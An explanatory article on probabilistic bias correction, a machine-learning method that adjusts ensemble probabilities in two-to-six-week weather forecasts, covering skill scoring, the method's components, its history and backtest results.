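# Probabilistic bias correction for weather forecasts two to six weeks ahead: measured skill and competition results

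## What a subseasonal forecast predicts and how its skill is measured

Probabilistic bias correction (PBC) is a machine-learning method that corrects systematic errors in existing weather models' forecasts several weeks ahead. Researchers at Microsoft, MIT, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and other institutions published it in *Nature* in October 2026. By then, an entry built on PBC had placed first in the AI Weather Quest, a real-time forecasting competition that ECMWF runs.

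A subseasonal forecast covers roughly two to six weeks ahead. It gives probabilities for a weekly average or total rather than for the weather on a particular day, such as the chance that a given week in March will rank among the warmest fifth of such weeks in a given place. Both the competition and the tests of PBC use week 3 (days 19 to 25 after the forecast goes out) and week 4 (days 26 to 32). Forecasters often call the subseasonal range the "predictability desert", as Jadwiga Richter and Everette Joseph wrote in Eos in October 2025. It lies beyond the reach of ordinary weather forecasts and is too short for the methods behind seasonal outlooks to work well.

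### Why day-by-day forecasts fail after about two weeks

A dynamical model uses physical equations to simulate the atmosphere and ocean step by step, starting from an estimate of their present state. That estimate always contains errors, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, the errors grow until the simulated weather is no closer to the real weather than the weather on a random day from the same season.

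Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled in five days and extrapolated from that rate. People usually credit the limit to Edward Lorenz, the MIT meteorologist who pioneered chaos theory. In its strict sense, the butterfly effect is the reason Lorenz gave in 1969 why better measurements might never extend the limit very far. In a flow with many scales of motion, small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones and then spread to larger scales, so each improvement in the starting state adds less forecast time than the last.

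Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated how far ahead midlatitude weather can be predicted in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They ran ECMWF's 9-kilometre model in groups of ten 20-day simulations from six starting dates. One set of runs began with a realistic amount of uncertainty about the starting state, and the other with a tenth of it. Midlatitude forecasts were useful to about ten days ahead at the time, and the tenfold reduction in uncertainty added up to five more days. One of their cases was a cold surge in northern Europe in January 2016, with temperatures more than 5 °C below normal. The 15-day forecast missed it, and a second run with a minutely different starting state put extreme cold over the United States instead.

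The limit is still in dispute. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and worked backwards from the weather that followed to find the starting conditions that would have predicted it best. With those conditions, useful skill lasted 27.5 days on average across their 2020 test cases. The procedure cannot produce a real forecast because it needs the outcome in advance. Part of the gain also seems to come from cancelling GraphCast's own faults. The same starting conditions cut the error at four days by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather, another AI model.

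*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason to be careful with this result. It argues that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out the fast, small-scale motions through which errors spread. As the time step shrank from 24 hours to one hour across four versions of Pangu-Weather, error growth came to look more like that of a physical model, and the useful range dropped from 9.3 days to 2.0. Slow error growth in an AI model is therefore weak evidence about the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim argue that their forecasts matched observed weather, which would be hard to explain if the large scales were not predictable for that long. Their point is fair, and the theoretical question looks open. This changes little for practical forecasting so far, because no one can yet identify those starting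 conditions beforehand.

### What a weekly average can still carry

The two-week limit applies to the sequence of daily weather, such as the date on which a particular storm crosses a particular coast. A seven-day average removes most of that detail, and what remains depends partly on slowly changing conditions. *The WWRP/WCRP S2S project and its achievements* (Vitart, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), a review of ten years of international work on subseasonal forecasting, places it between weather forecasting, which depends on the starting state of the atmosphere, and seasonal forecasting, which depends on conditions at the atmosphere's boundaries, such as sea temperature. Subseasonal forecasting depends partly on each.

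One slow influence is the Madden–Julian Oscillation (MJO), a broad region of cloud and rain that travels eastward through the tropics over one to two months. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) describes the MJO as affecting rain and temperature worldwide. Forecasters can predict it two to four weeks ahead, depending on the model, and Vitart and colleagues found that this range grew by three days on average between 2015 and 2023. Another slow influence is the stratospheric polar vortex, the ring of strong winds high above the winter pole. Its sudden breakdowns are predictable only one or two weeks ahead, but once one has happened, it improves forecasts of surface weather in some regions for weeks 3 to 6.

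Unusually wet or dry soil tends to stay that way for weeks to months. Dry ground cannot cool by evaporation, which helps heat and drought persist. In a study led by Judith Berner, soil moisture and snow were the dominant sources of predictability over land beyond four weeks, followed by the ocean, according to *Quantifying sources of subseasonal prediction skill in CESM2*, a summary by the climate-modelling collaboration M2LInES. Berner's team used one climate model's own simulations in place of observations, so the result applies to the skill a forecast could reach with a perfect model, which is well above that of present forecasts.

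These influences also do not reliably improve forecasts. Chidong Zhang pointed out in *Sources of MJO and S2S Predictability* (2024) that a model can benefit from the MJO, the stratosphere and the soil only if it can predict them. Even when models predict the MJO correctly, they underestimate its effect on the North Pacific and Europe, which Vitart and colleagues consider a major barrier to better forecasts there. The signal is also intermittent. Forecasts three or four weeks ahead are strikingly good during periods that researchers call "windows of opportunity", but Richter and Joseph stress that nobody can yet reliably predict when one will begin.

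Judah Cohen, an MIT research scientist and co-author of the PBC paper, said in an interview in Winn (2026), *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, that he had never completely believed in the two-week barrier. His reason was that the atmosphere keeps returning to the same patterns, and that one tends to follow another. Because this tendency only shifts the odds, a forecast must still give probabilities.

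### From an ensemble to five probabilities

To estimate those odds, a forecasting centre runs its model many times with slightly different inputs or settings. The runs are called members, and together they form an ensemble. ECMWF has produced 101 members every day since late June 2023; before that, it produced 51 twice a week. When the members disagree widely, confidence in the forecast should be low. Vitart and colleagues found that this still held fairly well in week 4 for winter winds over the northern midlatitudes, with a correlation of 0.59 between the spread of ECMWF's ensemble and the size of its error.

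The categories that the odds refer to are defined from past weather. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) use ERA5 as their record of the past in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, the preprint of the PBC paper. ERA5 is ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather since 1940, which combines a wide range of observations into a complete global grid. They use grid cells of 1.5 degrees of latitude and longitude, about 165 kilometres across at the equator. The competition also bases its categories on ERA5, but it judges new forecasts against ERA5T, the first release of the same data.

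For each cell and target week, forecasters collect 100 weekly values from the past 20 years. Each year contributes five values, one for the week that starts on the same date and four for the weeks that start two and four days earlier and later. Four limits divide the sorted values into five bins of 20, called quintiles. A forecaster with no information beyond this record would give each quintile a probability of 20%. Meteorologists here call this baseline forecast climatology.

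This baseline is easy to beat, perhaps a little too easy for temperature. The climate has warmed over those 20 years, so in many places temperatures now probably fall in the top quintile of the record more than one week in five. A forecast can therefore gain some skill just by giving warmer temperatures a higher probability.

### Raw and debiased forecasts

The simplest way to turn an ensemble into probabilities is to count. With $M$ members, where $\hat{y}_m$ is the value in member $m$ and $q(k)$ is the upper limit of quintile $k$, the forecast probability of ending up below that limit is

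$$F(k)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_m<q(k)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. $F$ is cumulative, so $F(2)$ is the chance of landing in either of the two lowest quintiles, and $F(5)$ is always 1.

If the limits $q(k)$ come from ERA5, the result is the raw forecast, which includes any systematic error in the model. Such errors are large at this range because small errors at each time step accumulate over weeks. Suppose a model has drifted 2 °C too warm by week 3, and the top quintile of observed weeks begins at 12 °C. If 60 of 101 members are above 12 °C, the raw forecast gives the top quintile a probability of 59%, much of which is due to the drift.

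Forecasting centres deal with this by using hindcasts, which are forecasts that the current model makes for past dates. ECMWF's hindcasts cover the past 20 years with 11 members each. Guan and colleagues pool nine neighbouring hindcast dates, which gives 9 × 20 × 11 = 1,980 simulated weeks for each target date and cell, and take the quintile limits from those weeks. In the example, the model's own top quintile would begin near 14 °C, since its hindcasts also run 2 °C too warm. If only 25 members exceed 14 °C, the probability drops to 25%. This is the debiased forecast, which shows how warm the week is relative to the model's own hindcasts. The procedure is ECMWF's standard practice.

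Swapping the limits removes errors in the model's overall range of weather, but it doesn't correct a model that responds too weakly to the MJO or whose members agree with each other too closely. In Guan and colleagues' tests, the swap took ECMWF's temperature and pressure forecasts from less skillful than climatology to more skillful, but it did not improve the rain and snow forecasts. PBC is designed to reduce the remaining errors by learning corrections to the probabilities themselves.

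### The ranked probability skill score

A single outcome cannot prove a forecast of 30% right or wrong, so scoring works on many forecasts at once. The measure that both the preprint and the competition use starts from the ranked probability score (RPS), an error score in which lower is better:

$$\mathrm{RPS}=\sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(F(k)-O(k)\bigr)^2.$$

Here $O(k)$ is 1 if the observed value fell below limit $k$ and 0 if it did not. Because the probabilities are cumulative, a near miss costs less than a distant one. The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) then compares the total error of the forecast with that of climatology:

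$$\mathrm{RPSS}=1-\frac{\sum \mathrm{RPS}_{\text{forecast}}}{\sum \mathrm{RPS}_{\text{climatology}}}.$$

The sums run over weeks and grid cells, with each cell weighted by its area. A perfect forecast scores 1, climatology scores 0, and a negative score means the forecast did worse than climatology's flat 20%. For yes-or-no events, such as extreme rain, the Brier skill score makes the same comparison for a single threshold.

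Take one cell and one week, with forecast probabilities of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% from the lowest quintile to the highest. The forecast leans towards warmth. Its cumulative probabilities are 0.10, 0.25, 0.45, 0.70 and 1, and those of climatology are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the top quintile occurs, $O$ is 0 for the first four limits and 1 for the last, so

$$\mathrm{RPS}=0.10^2+0.25^2+0.45^2+0.70^2+0^2=0.765.$$

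Climatology's error is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.2, so the RPSS for that week is 1 − 0.765/1.2 = 0.36. If the bottom quintile occurs instead, $O$ is 1 in all four terms. The forecast's error is then 0.81 + 0.5625 + 0.3025 + 0.09 = 1.765, climatology's is still 1.2, and the RPSS is −0.47.

| Quintile that occurs | Forecast probability | RPS of forecast | RPS of climatology | RPSS for that week |
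|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10% | 1.765 | 1.2 | −0.47 |
| Second | 15% | 0.965 | 0.6 | −0.61 |
| Middle | 20% | 0.465 | 0.4 | −0.16 |
| Fourth | 25% | 0.365 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| Highest | 30% | 0.765 | 1.2 | 0.36 |

Suppose that these probabilities are exactly right, so that over many such weeks the lowest quintile occurs 10% of the time, the second 15%, and so on. Weighting each row by its probability gives an average RPS of 0.735 for the forecast and 0.80 for climatology. The long-run RPSS is therefore 1 − 0.735/0.80, or about 0.08. Even though the forecast's probabilities are exactly right and it makes the top quintile three times as likely as the bottom one, its average RPS is only 8% lower than climatology's, and it scores worse than climatology in 45% of weeks.

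Scores at this range look small for that reason. The existing systems that Guan and colleagues set out to improve mostly score between 0.03 and 0.19. With the same even tilt and perfectly calibrated probabilities, an RPSS of 0.03 corresponds to a forecast of about 14, 17, 20, 23 and 26%, and an RPSS of 0.19 to about 5, 12, 20, 28 and 35%. Real skill varies more from week to week than this because of the windows of opportunity. A forecaster who issued climatology in 97 weeks out of 100 and was certain and correct in the other three would also score about 0.03.

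The score punishes exaggeration severely. If the true cumulative probabilities are $F^*(k)$ and the forecaster issues $F(k)$, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RPS}]=\sum_{k}F^*(k)\bigl(1-F^*(k)\bigr)+\sum_{k}\bigl(F(k)-F^*(k)\bigr)^2.$$

The first sum is the uncertainty that no forecaster with the same information can remove. The second is the error added by stating the wrong probabilities. Suppose the true probabilities are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, as before, but the forecaster doubles each departure from 20% and issues 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40%. The second sum is then 0.065, and the expected error rises from 0.735 to 0.80. This is the same as the expected error of climatology, so the forecast has zero skill even though it always shifts the probabilities in the right direction. A method that only corrects probabilities could therefore improve a model that contains a real signal but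 shows no skill.

### How well physics-based models did before the competition

Before launching the AI Weather Quest in August 2025, ECMWF scored six operational dynamical models on temperature, precipitation and sea-level pressure forecasts issued between July 2024 and June 2025 (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Weather Quest*). Only two models, ECMWF's own and Canada's, consistently beat climatology. Skill fell from week 3 to week 4, and precipitation was the hardest of the three variables to predict. ECMWF's week 3 temperature forecasts did better in the tropics than at middle and high latitudes.

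Some of the failures are due to small ensembles. An ensemble of $M$ members drawn at random from climatology contains no information, so it should score zero. But the probabilities counted from its members vary by chance, and the second sum in the formula above penalises that variation. The expected RPSS is $-1/M$, which is −0.20 for five members, −0.125 for eight and only −0.01 for 101. Vitart and colleagues list five members a day for the Japanese model and eight for the Korean one as of November 2024, although a centre can reduce the penalty by pooling runs from several days. When Talib and colleagues adjusted the scores for ensemble size, these two models scored above climatology for temperature and pressure, but most of the models still scored below it for precipitation. The competition makes no such adjustment, partly because some AI entries have no ensemble to adjust for.

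ECMWF's lead may also be partly due to scoring the forecasts against ERA5T. ECMWF produces ERA5T with its own modelling system, and Talib and colleagues warn that this may favour similar models.

Vitart and colleagues report somewhat better results for forecasts from 2018 to 2023. Several models still beat climatology at days 26 to 32 for temperature in the northern midlatitudes and the Arctic. An equal-weight combination of the models did so over most land areas up to week 4 for temperature and week 3 for precipitation. These scores are not directly comparable with those from ECMWF's later evaluation, which used five categories instead of three and covered different years and a different set of models. Both evaluations show that by 2025 temperature forecasts could beat climatology three or four weeks ahead, but that most single models could not do so for precipitation.

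## How probabilistic bias correction works

PBC adjusts the probabilities counted from a weather model's ensemble without changing the model itself. It bases the adjustment on a record of the model's past probabilities and the weather that followed. Two small statistical models correct the forecast separately. Debias++ removes the model's average past error, while Persistence++ blends the forecast with climatology and recent weather. PBC then corrects any invalid probabilities and averages the two forecasts.

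Guan and colleagues designed the method to work with any model that has a long enough record of past forecasts. It raised the skill of ECMWF's ensemble, PoET (a neural network that corrects all members of that ensemble together) and AIFS-SUBS (ECMWF's AI model for subseasonal ranges).

### The input

For each grid cell, PBC starts from the cumulative probabilities $F(1)$ to $F(4)$ and handles each quintile limit separately. Its record for a limit lists past forecast probabilities, each paired with the outcome $O$ (1 if the week's value fell below the limit, 0 if not).

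Most of this record consists of hindcasts, and the outcomes come from ERA5. PBC compares each observed week with the quintile limits for its own date. For a week in March 2012, for example, the limits come from the 20 years before 2012. Because PBC learns from these outcomes, it can pick up the effect of recent warming on how often each quintile occurs.

### Debias++

For each cell and limit, Debias++ works out how far the model's average forecast probability has differed from the observed frequency, and subtracts that difference from the new forecast:

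$$\tilde{F}(k)=F(k)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\bigl(F_t(k)-O_t(k)\bigr).$$

$S$ is the set of target weeks from the previous 20 years that fall near the same time of year. This shift gives the smallest squared error of any constant shift over the weeks in $S$. Since the RPS is a sum of squared errors, Debias++ minimises the score that Guan and colleagues use to judge the forecasts. If the shifted value is below 0 or above 1, Debias++ sets it to 0 or 1.

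The table below uses invented numbers to show a correction for rainfall in one grid cell. Over the past 20 years, the model gave the driest quintile an average probability of 30%, but rainfall was in that quintile in only 20% of weeks.

| Chance of falling below | Past average forecast | Past frequency | Gap (points) | New forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 1 | 30% | 20% | 10 | 36% | 26% |
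| Limit 2 | 52% | 40% | 12 | 58% | 46% |
| Limit 3 | 70% | 60% | 10 | 75% | 65% |
| Limit 4 | 86% | 80% | 6 | 90% | 84% |

The new forecast gives the driest quintile a 36% chance. Because the model gives it 30% on average, only the other 6 points are information about this week. The corrected forecast keeps those 6 points and removes the 10-point dry bias, which leaves 26%. From driest to wettest, the five quintiles change from 36, 22, 17, 15 and 10% to 26, 20, 19, 19 and 16%. If the corrected probabilities are exactly right, the expected RPSS rises from −0.03 to 0.01. The uncorrected score is negative because the dry bias lowers it more than the information about the week raises it.

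Debias++ can use past weeks within 14, 28 or 35 days of the target date. For each forecast, it uses the window with the lowest average RPS over the previous three years. A narrow window matches the season more closely but contains fewer weeks, so chance has more influence on the correction. Over 20 years, the 14-day window contains about 80 separate weeks (four a year) and the 35-day window about 200 (ten a year). If those weeks were independent, chance errors in the correction would lower the RPSS by roughly one divided by the number of weeks, or about 0.013 for the narrowest window and 0.005 for the widest. Small ensembles lose skill for the same reason. The difference between windows matters for precipitation, where debiased ECMWF's skill is close to zero.

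A constant shift cannot fix every fault. The forecaster in the earlier example doubles every departure from 20% and so loses all skill. If that forecaster leans towards warmth as often as towards cold, the average forecast is correct, so the gap is zero and Debias++ changes nothing.

### Persistence++

Persistence++ can correct this kind of exaggeration because it also learns how much weight the forecast deserves. "Persistence" is the forecaster's term for assuming that present conditions will continue. For each cell and limit, Persistence++ fits a linear regression that predicts the outcome from four quantities:

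$$\tilde{F}(k)=\beta_0+\beta_1 C(k)+\beta_2 O_{\text{latest}}(k)+\beta_3 O_{\text{earlier}}(k)+\beta_4 F(k).$$

$C(k)$ is the share of the past 20 years in which the week starting on the same calendar date fell below its limit. $O_{\text{latest}}(k)$ is the outcome for the last complete week before the forecast goes out. $O_{\text{earlier}}(k)$ is the outcome for a week that began 18 days before that week for week 3 forecasts, or 25 days before it for week 4. $F(k)$ is the model's forecast. The fitted weights $\beta$ minimise the squared error over the whole training record, so Persistence++ also minimises the RPS directly. Unlike Debias++, it uses the same weights all year.

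Weighting the exaggerating forecaster's forecasts and climatology by 0.5 each would turn its probabilities of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% into the correct 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. The long-run RPSS would rise from 0 to 0.08.

Another invented example shows the role of recent weather. Suppose a temperature forecast gives a 70% chance of staying below the top quintile, and that the same calendar week did so in 75% of the past 20 years. The latest week was in the top quintile, so its outcome is 0; the earlier week was not, so its outcome is 1. With weights of 0.05 for the constant, 0.40 for climatology, 0.08 and 0.03 for the two past weeks and 0.45 for the forecast, the result is

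$$0.05+0.40\times0.75+0.08\times0+0.03\times1+0.45\times0.70=0.695.$$

The top quintile therefore gets about 30%. If the latest week had been cooler, it would have got about 22%.

Some of the forecast probabilities that go into the regression are already debiased. For ECMWF's temperature and pressure forecasts and for AIFS-SUBS, Guan and colleagues calculate the probabilities using the model's own quintile limits, as in the standard debiasing procedure. For PoET and for ECMWF's precipitation forecasts, they use the observed limits. Debias++ always uses the observed limits.

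The regression may also give ECMWF's forecasts somewhat too little weight. Many of its training examples are hindcasts with 11 members, while the forecasts it now corrects have 101. Probabilities calculated from 11 members vary more by chance, and a regression gives noisier inputs less weight.

### Repairing and averaging the results

Because PBC corrects the probability for each of the four limits separately, the results can contradict each other. A corrected forecast might give a 48% chance of falling below the second limit and a 42% chance of falling below the third. This is impossible, since any week below the second limit is also below the third. PBC repairs such cases with isotonic regression, which finds the closest set of probabilities that never decreases from one limit to the next. Here it replaces both with their average, 45%.

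The repair cannot make the RPS worse, whatever the weather turns out to be. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities at the lower and higher limit, with $a>b$. Let $m$ be their average and $d$ half the difference between them. Then

$$(a-O_1)^2+(b-O_2)^2=(m-O_1)^2+(m-O_2)^2+2d^2+2d\,(O_2-O_1),$$

where $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the outcomes at the lower and higher limit. A week below the lower limit is also below the higher one, so $O_2-O_1$ is 0 or 1 and never negative. The original error is therefore larger than the repaired error by at least $2d^2$. In the example, the repair lowers the RPS by 0.0018 if the week falls outside the two limits and by 0.0618 if it falls between them.

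The same holds when the repair involves three or four limits. Any average of two valid forecasts is also valid, so the valid forecasts form a convex set. Every possible outcome belongs to that set too. Moving a point from outside a convex set to the nearest point in the set brings it closer to every point in the set, and hence to whatever outcome occurs. This guarantee applies only when the original forecast contains a contradiction, and the guaranteed gain is small when the contradiction is small.

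PBC then takes the plain average of the two repaired forecasts. For any probabilities $a$ and $b$ that the two corrections give for the same limit,

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-O\right)^2=\frac{(a-O)^2+(b-O)^2}{2}-\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}.$$

The average's error is never larger than the mean of the two corrections' errors, and averaging helps more when the corrections disagree more. Suppose both have an average RPS of 0.80, the same as climatology, but their probabilities differ by 10 percentage points at each limit. Their average then has an RPS of 0.79, or an RPSS of about 0.013. If one correction is much better than the other, the average can still do worse than the better one alone. Averaging helps here because Debias++ and Persistence++ have similar aims but use different information.

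### Training on past data only

Testing a correction on the same years used to fit it would overstate its skill. To avoid this, Guan and colleagues retrain PBC for each day's forecast using only data that would have been available when the forecast was issued. For a forecast issued on 20 November 2025 for the week beginning 15 December, they train only on weeks that had ended by then. They follow the same rule when choosing the window in Debias++ and when testing on past years, so a test forecast for 2016 uses no data from 2017.

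The rule does not cover choices that stay fixed throughout the tests, such as the three candidate windows or the type of quintile limits for each variable. Researchers can make such choices with earlier results in mind, even unintentionally. Real-time forecasts are a stricter test in this respect, because nobody knows the outcomes when they are made.

Daily retraining is practical because PBC has few parameters and fits them with simple averages and regressions. Each grid cell needs four shifts and 20 regression weights, or about 700,000 numbers for a global pressure forecast on a 1.5-degree grid. PoET has about 27 million parameters. Most of the computation for a forecast goes into running the weather model and its hindcasts, which a centre needs for ordinary debiasing anyway. Guan and colleagues suggest that PBC could therefore suit forecasting centres with few resources. They have released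 open-source code for PBC and their experiments, and the code for PoET is also public.

### Tests of each part

Guan and colleagues also scored Debias++ and Persistence++ separately, using ECMWF forecasts for 2016–2024 and PoET forecasts for 2024. Both sets of forecasts covered six targets: temperature, precipitation and pressure in weeks 3 and 4.

On ECMWF's ensemble, each part alone beat the raw forecast on all six targets. Persistence++ alone also beat debiased ECMWF, a stronger baseline, on every target except week 4 pressure. Debias++ contributed less, which is unsurprising because its shift has much the same effect as swapping the quintile limits.

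For temperature and pressure, some of the advantage of Persistence++ over Debias++ comes from its input, because Persistence++ starts from debiased probabilities and Debias++ from raw ones. On its training data, the Persistence++ regression could always match debiased ECMWF by giving that forecast a weight of 1 and everything else 0. It can do worse than debiased ECMWF on new data only because it must estimate five weights from a limited record, or because the relationships change. That probably happened with week 4 pressure, where there is little signal to learn from.

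Debias++ helped PoET more, improving all six targets. PoET has already learned to correct ECMWF's ensemble, so this suggests that a large neural network can still leave average errors that a simple shift removes. Part of the gain may come from Debias++ updating its correction as new weeks of data come in, whereas PoET learned from hindcasts for 2004–2022.

Averaging Debias++ and Persistence++ gave the most consistent results across both input models. This is the best argument for keeping Debias++, since the ECMWF results alone suggest it is unnecessary. The tests do not show how much recent weather, climatology and a better weighting of the forecast each contribute to the benefit of Persistence++.

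### From a US forecasting contest to PBC

PBC grew out of work that began with the Subseasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo, a competition launched in 2017 by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages water in the western states. Every two weeks for a year, contestants forecast temperature and precipitation in the western United States for weeks 3–4 and weeks 5–6. Judah Cohen, Paulo Orenstein and Lester Mackey, who later co-wrote the PBC paper, took part with Jessica Hwang and Ernest Fraenkel. According to *Using machine learning to improve subseasonal climate forecasting*, from MIT News, the team won three out of four temperature categories. The contest had only four categories across both variables and both ranges, so that count probably includes precipitation.

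In *Improving Subseasonal Forecasting in the Western U.S. with Machine Learning*, Hwang, Orenstein and colleagues (2018) combined two regression models. One selected the most useful predictors from many weather measurements and model forecasts. The other used only the history of the variable it was predicting and looked for similar past episodes. The team's Microsoft project page, *Subseasonal Climate Forecasting*, reports that over 2011–2018 each model alone beat the debiased forecasts of CFSv2, the main US dynamical model. Combining both with CFSv2 raised CFSv2's skill by 40–50% for temperature and 129–169% for precipitation. The team concluded that it should combine physical models and machine learning because they had different strengths.

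An intermediate step showed how much systematic error can reduce a dynamical model's accuracy. *Learned Benchmarks for Subseasonal Forecasting* introduced Climatology++, which forecasts by averaging only past observations and adapts which years and dates it includes. It was 9% more accurate than the dynamical model CFSv2 for US precipitation, although it used no information about the current state of the atmosphere.

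PBC's direct predecessor is adaptive bias correction. Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting*, which *Nature Communications* published in 2023. The method averages Climatology++ with Dynamical++, which removes a model's average past error much as Debias++ does, and an earlier version of Persistence++, which combines the forecast with climatology and recent weather.

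Mouatadid and colleagues tested it on the contiguous United States for 2018–2021. They measured skill as the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal, so the scores are not comparable with RPSS. Applied to ECMWF's model, the method raised temperature skill by 60–90%, from baselines of 0.18–0.25, and precipitation skill by 40–69%, from baselines of 0.11–0.15. It also brought several weaker models close to ECMWF's level, which suggests that much of the gap between good and bad models comes from systematic error that a simple correction can reduce.

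| | Adaptive bias correction | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| What it corrects | One predicted value per cell | Four cumulative probabilities per cell |
| Components | Dynamical++, Climatology++, Persistence++ | Debias++, Persistence++ |
| Past years used to find the average error | 12 | 20 |
| Forecast period in the tests | Two weeks | One week |
| Area in the tests | Contiguous United States | World |

The older method corrected single values, such as the average temperature over two weeks. To get probabilities from it, Mouatadid and colleagues corrected the ensemble average and then shifted every member by the same amount. With ECMWF's 51 members, this gave 51 values from Dynamical++ and 51 from Persistence++, and Climatology++ added one more. The forecast probabilities were the shares of these 103 values above or below a threshold. This beat ECMWF's raw probabilities and two standard corrections,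 but the researchers noted that a method trained directly on a probabilistic score would be better.

The workaround moves all members together, so it changes where an ensemble is centred but not its spread or shape. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model produces too many moderately rainy weeks and gives the driest and wettest quintiles only 10% each on average. If its average rainfall is exactly right, the older method has nothing to correct. Debias++ corrects a gap of 10 points at the lowest limit and another of 10 points, in the opposite direction, at the highest, which raises both outer quintiles to 20% on average.

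This flexibility should be particularly useful for precipitation, because rainfall has a lopsided distribution, with many dry or nearly dry weeks and a few very wet ones. The tradeoff is that PBC loses the detail within each quintile. A corrected forecast gives the probability that a week will fall in the wettest fifth, but not whether a week in that fifth will be slightly or extremely wet. PBC also doesn't produce corrected ensemble members, which a user would need to calculate, for example, the chance that two distant regions have a drought at the same time.

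### What PBC cannot correct

PBC contains no physics. Its information about the coming weather comes only from the input model, climatology and the weather of two past weeks. If a model's forecasts for some cell have no relation to what happens there, Persistence++ can at best ignore them and use climatology and recent weather. Guan and colleagues describe PBC as a complement to better models rather than a replacement. A better input model also gives PBC more signal to preserve.

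PBC also corrects each cell in isolation. If a model regularly puts a band of rain a few hundred kilometres too far north, the useful forecast for one cell may be the model's forecast for another, which PBC does not use. PoET can use such patterns because it processes the whole map, which is one reason to apply PBC to PoET's output as well as to ECMWF's.

The corrections do not account for the large-scale weather pattern, except as far as the forecast itself or recent local weather reflects it. A model may underestimate rain during one phase of the MJO and overestimate it during another, and these errors partly cancel in a 20-year average. Mouatadid and colleagues found that the benefit of the older method depended on such conditions. For US precipitation in weeks 3–4, it scored 0.21 overall, against 0.15 for debiased ECMWF. In the 15% of forecasts with at least five favourable conditions,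 the scores were 0.27 and 0.08. They identified those conditions from the same forecasts they scored, so the contrast is probably too large. It still suggests that varying the correction with the state of the atmosphere could improve it, if the record were long enough to learn how.

PBC assumes that a model's future errors will resemble its past ones, and climate change can make this assumption wrong. Adaptive bias correction nearly eliminated CFSv2's wet bias over the United States, from 8.3 mm to −0.5 mm per two-week period, but only reduced ECMWF's dry bias from −8.1 mm to −6.2 mm. Mouatadid and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors may reflect recent regional changes, such as lower rainfall in the Southeast, that a correction learned from earlier years would miss. Model upgrades cause a similar problem, though for ECMWF, new hindcasts from the upgraded model solve much of it.

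Hindcasts from AI models are a less reliable guide to errors in new forecasts. AIFS-SUBS was trained on ERA5 data for 1979–2006 and 2012–2024, so most of its hindcasts from the past 20 years cover weather in its training data. Its errors on those dates may be smaller than its errors on new dates, or different in kind, and PBC would then learn a correction that only partly fits new forecasts. PBC still improved the model's forecasts for 2025, a year outside the training data, so the hindcast errors must have been similar enough to the new ones for the correction to help.

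## Tests on past forecasts from physics-based and AI models

Most of the evidence for PBC comes from tests on past forecasts. Guan and colleagues corrected each forecast using only earlier data, then scored it against the recorded weather. They did this with nine years of ECMWF forecasts and one year each of AIFS-SUBS and PoET forecasts. They also compared corrected ECMWF forecasts with those of FuXi-S2S, an AI model, over five years. The corrected forecasts scored higher in all of these tests, mostly by a few hundredths in RPSS.

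The scores here come from the revised preprint, which predates the *Nature* article. The percentage gains in the preprint's first version differ from these by at most two points.

### How the replay works

The main test covers ECMWF forecasts for 2016–2024. For most of that period ECMWF issued them on Mondays and Thursdays, so the target weeks begin on Fridays and Mondays. There are 939 such dates, not counting 29 February. Each date has six scores, one for each of three variables at each of two ranges.

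The global grid has about 29,000 cells. Guan and colleagues evaluate pressure forecasts in every cell, but temperature and precipitation forecasts only in cells that are at least half land. For precipitation, they also leave out cells so dry that even the highest quintile limit is zero.

The inputs are the forecasts ECMWF issued at the time, which a public archive has stored since May 2015. PBC therefore had to correct forecasts through nine years of model upgrades and an increase from 51 to 101 ensemble members in 2023, as it would have in daily use.

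The replay is slightly easier than live forecasting in one respect, because PBC's training data can include a week that ended only the day before the forecast was issued. ERA5T usually runs about five days behind, so a live system needs another source for the latest days or has to use an older week. This probably makes little difference, since the latest week is one of four inputs to Persistence++, and losing one week from a 20-year record would barely change Debias++.

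The 939 target weeks overlap. A week that begins on a Monday shares three days with the week that begins that Friday, which shares four days with the week that begins the next Monday. Nine years contain only about 470 non-overlapping weeks, and even those are not independent, because a spell of dry soil or an active MJO can affect several in a row. A test that treated all 939 weeks as independent would overstate the certainty of the results.

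The revised preprint therefore uses a block bootstrap, which draws runs of consecutive dates at random, with repetition, until it has an artificial test period as long as the real one. It recalculates the scores for that period and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated scores shows how much the result depends on which weeks were in the test. Guan and colleagues call an improvement significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

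### Temperature and pressure forecasts from ECMWF

The table shows the percentage gains beside the starting scores. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming for temperature and pressure that the larger percentage belongs to week 4, where the starting score is lower.

| Baseline | Variable | RPSS of baseline | Change with PBC | RPSS with PBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ECMWF | Temperature, pressure | Below 0 | Becomes positive | As in the two rows below |
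| Debiased ECMWF | Temperature | 0.07–0.10 | +26–37% | About 0.10–0.13 |
| Debiased ECMWF | Pressure | 0.06–0.11 | +16–32% | About 0.08–0.13 |
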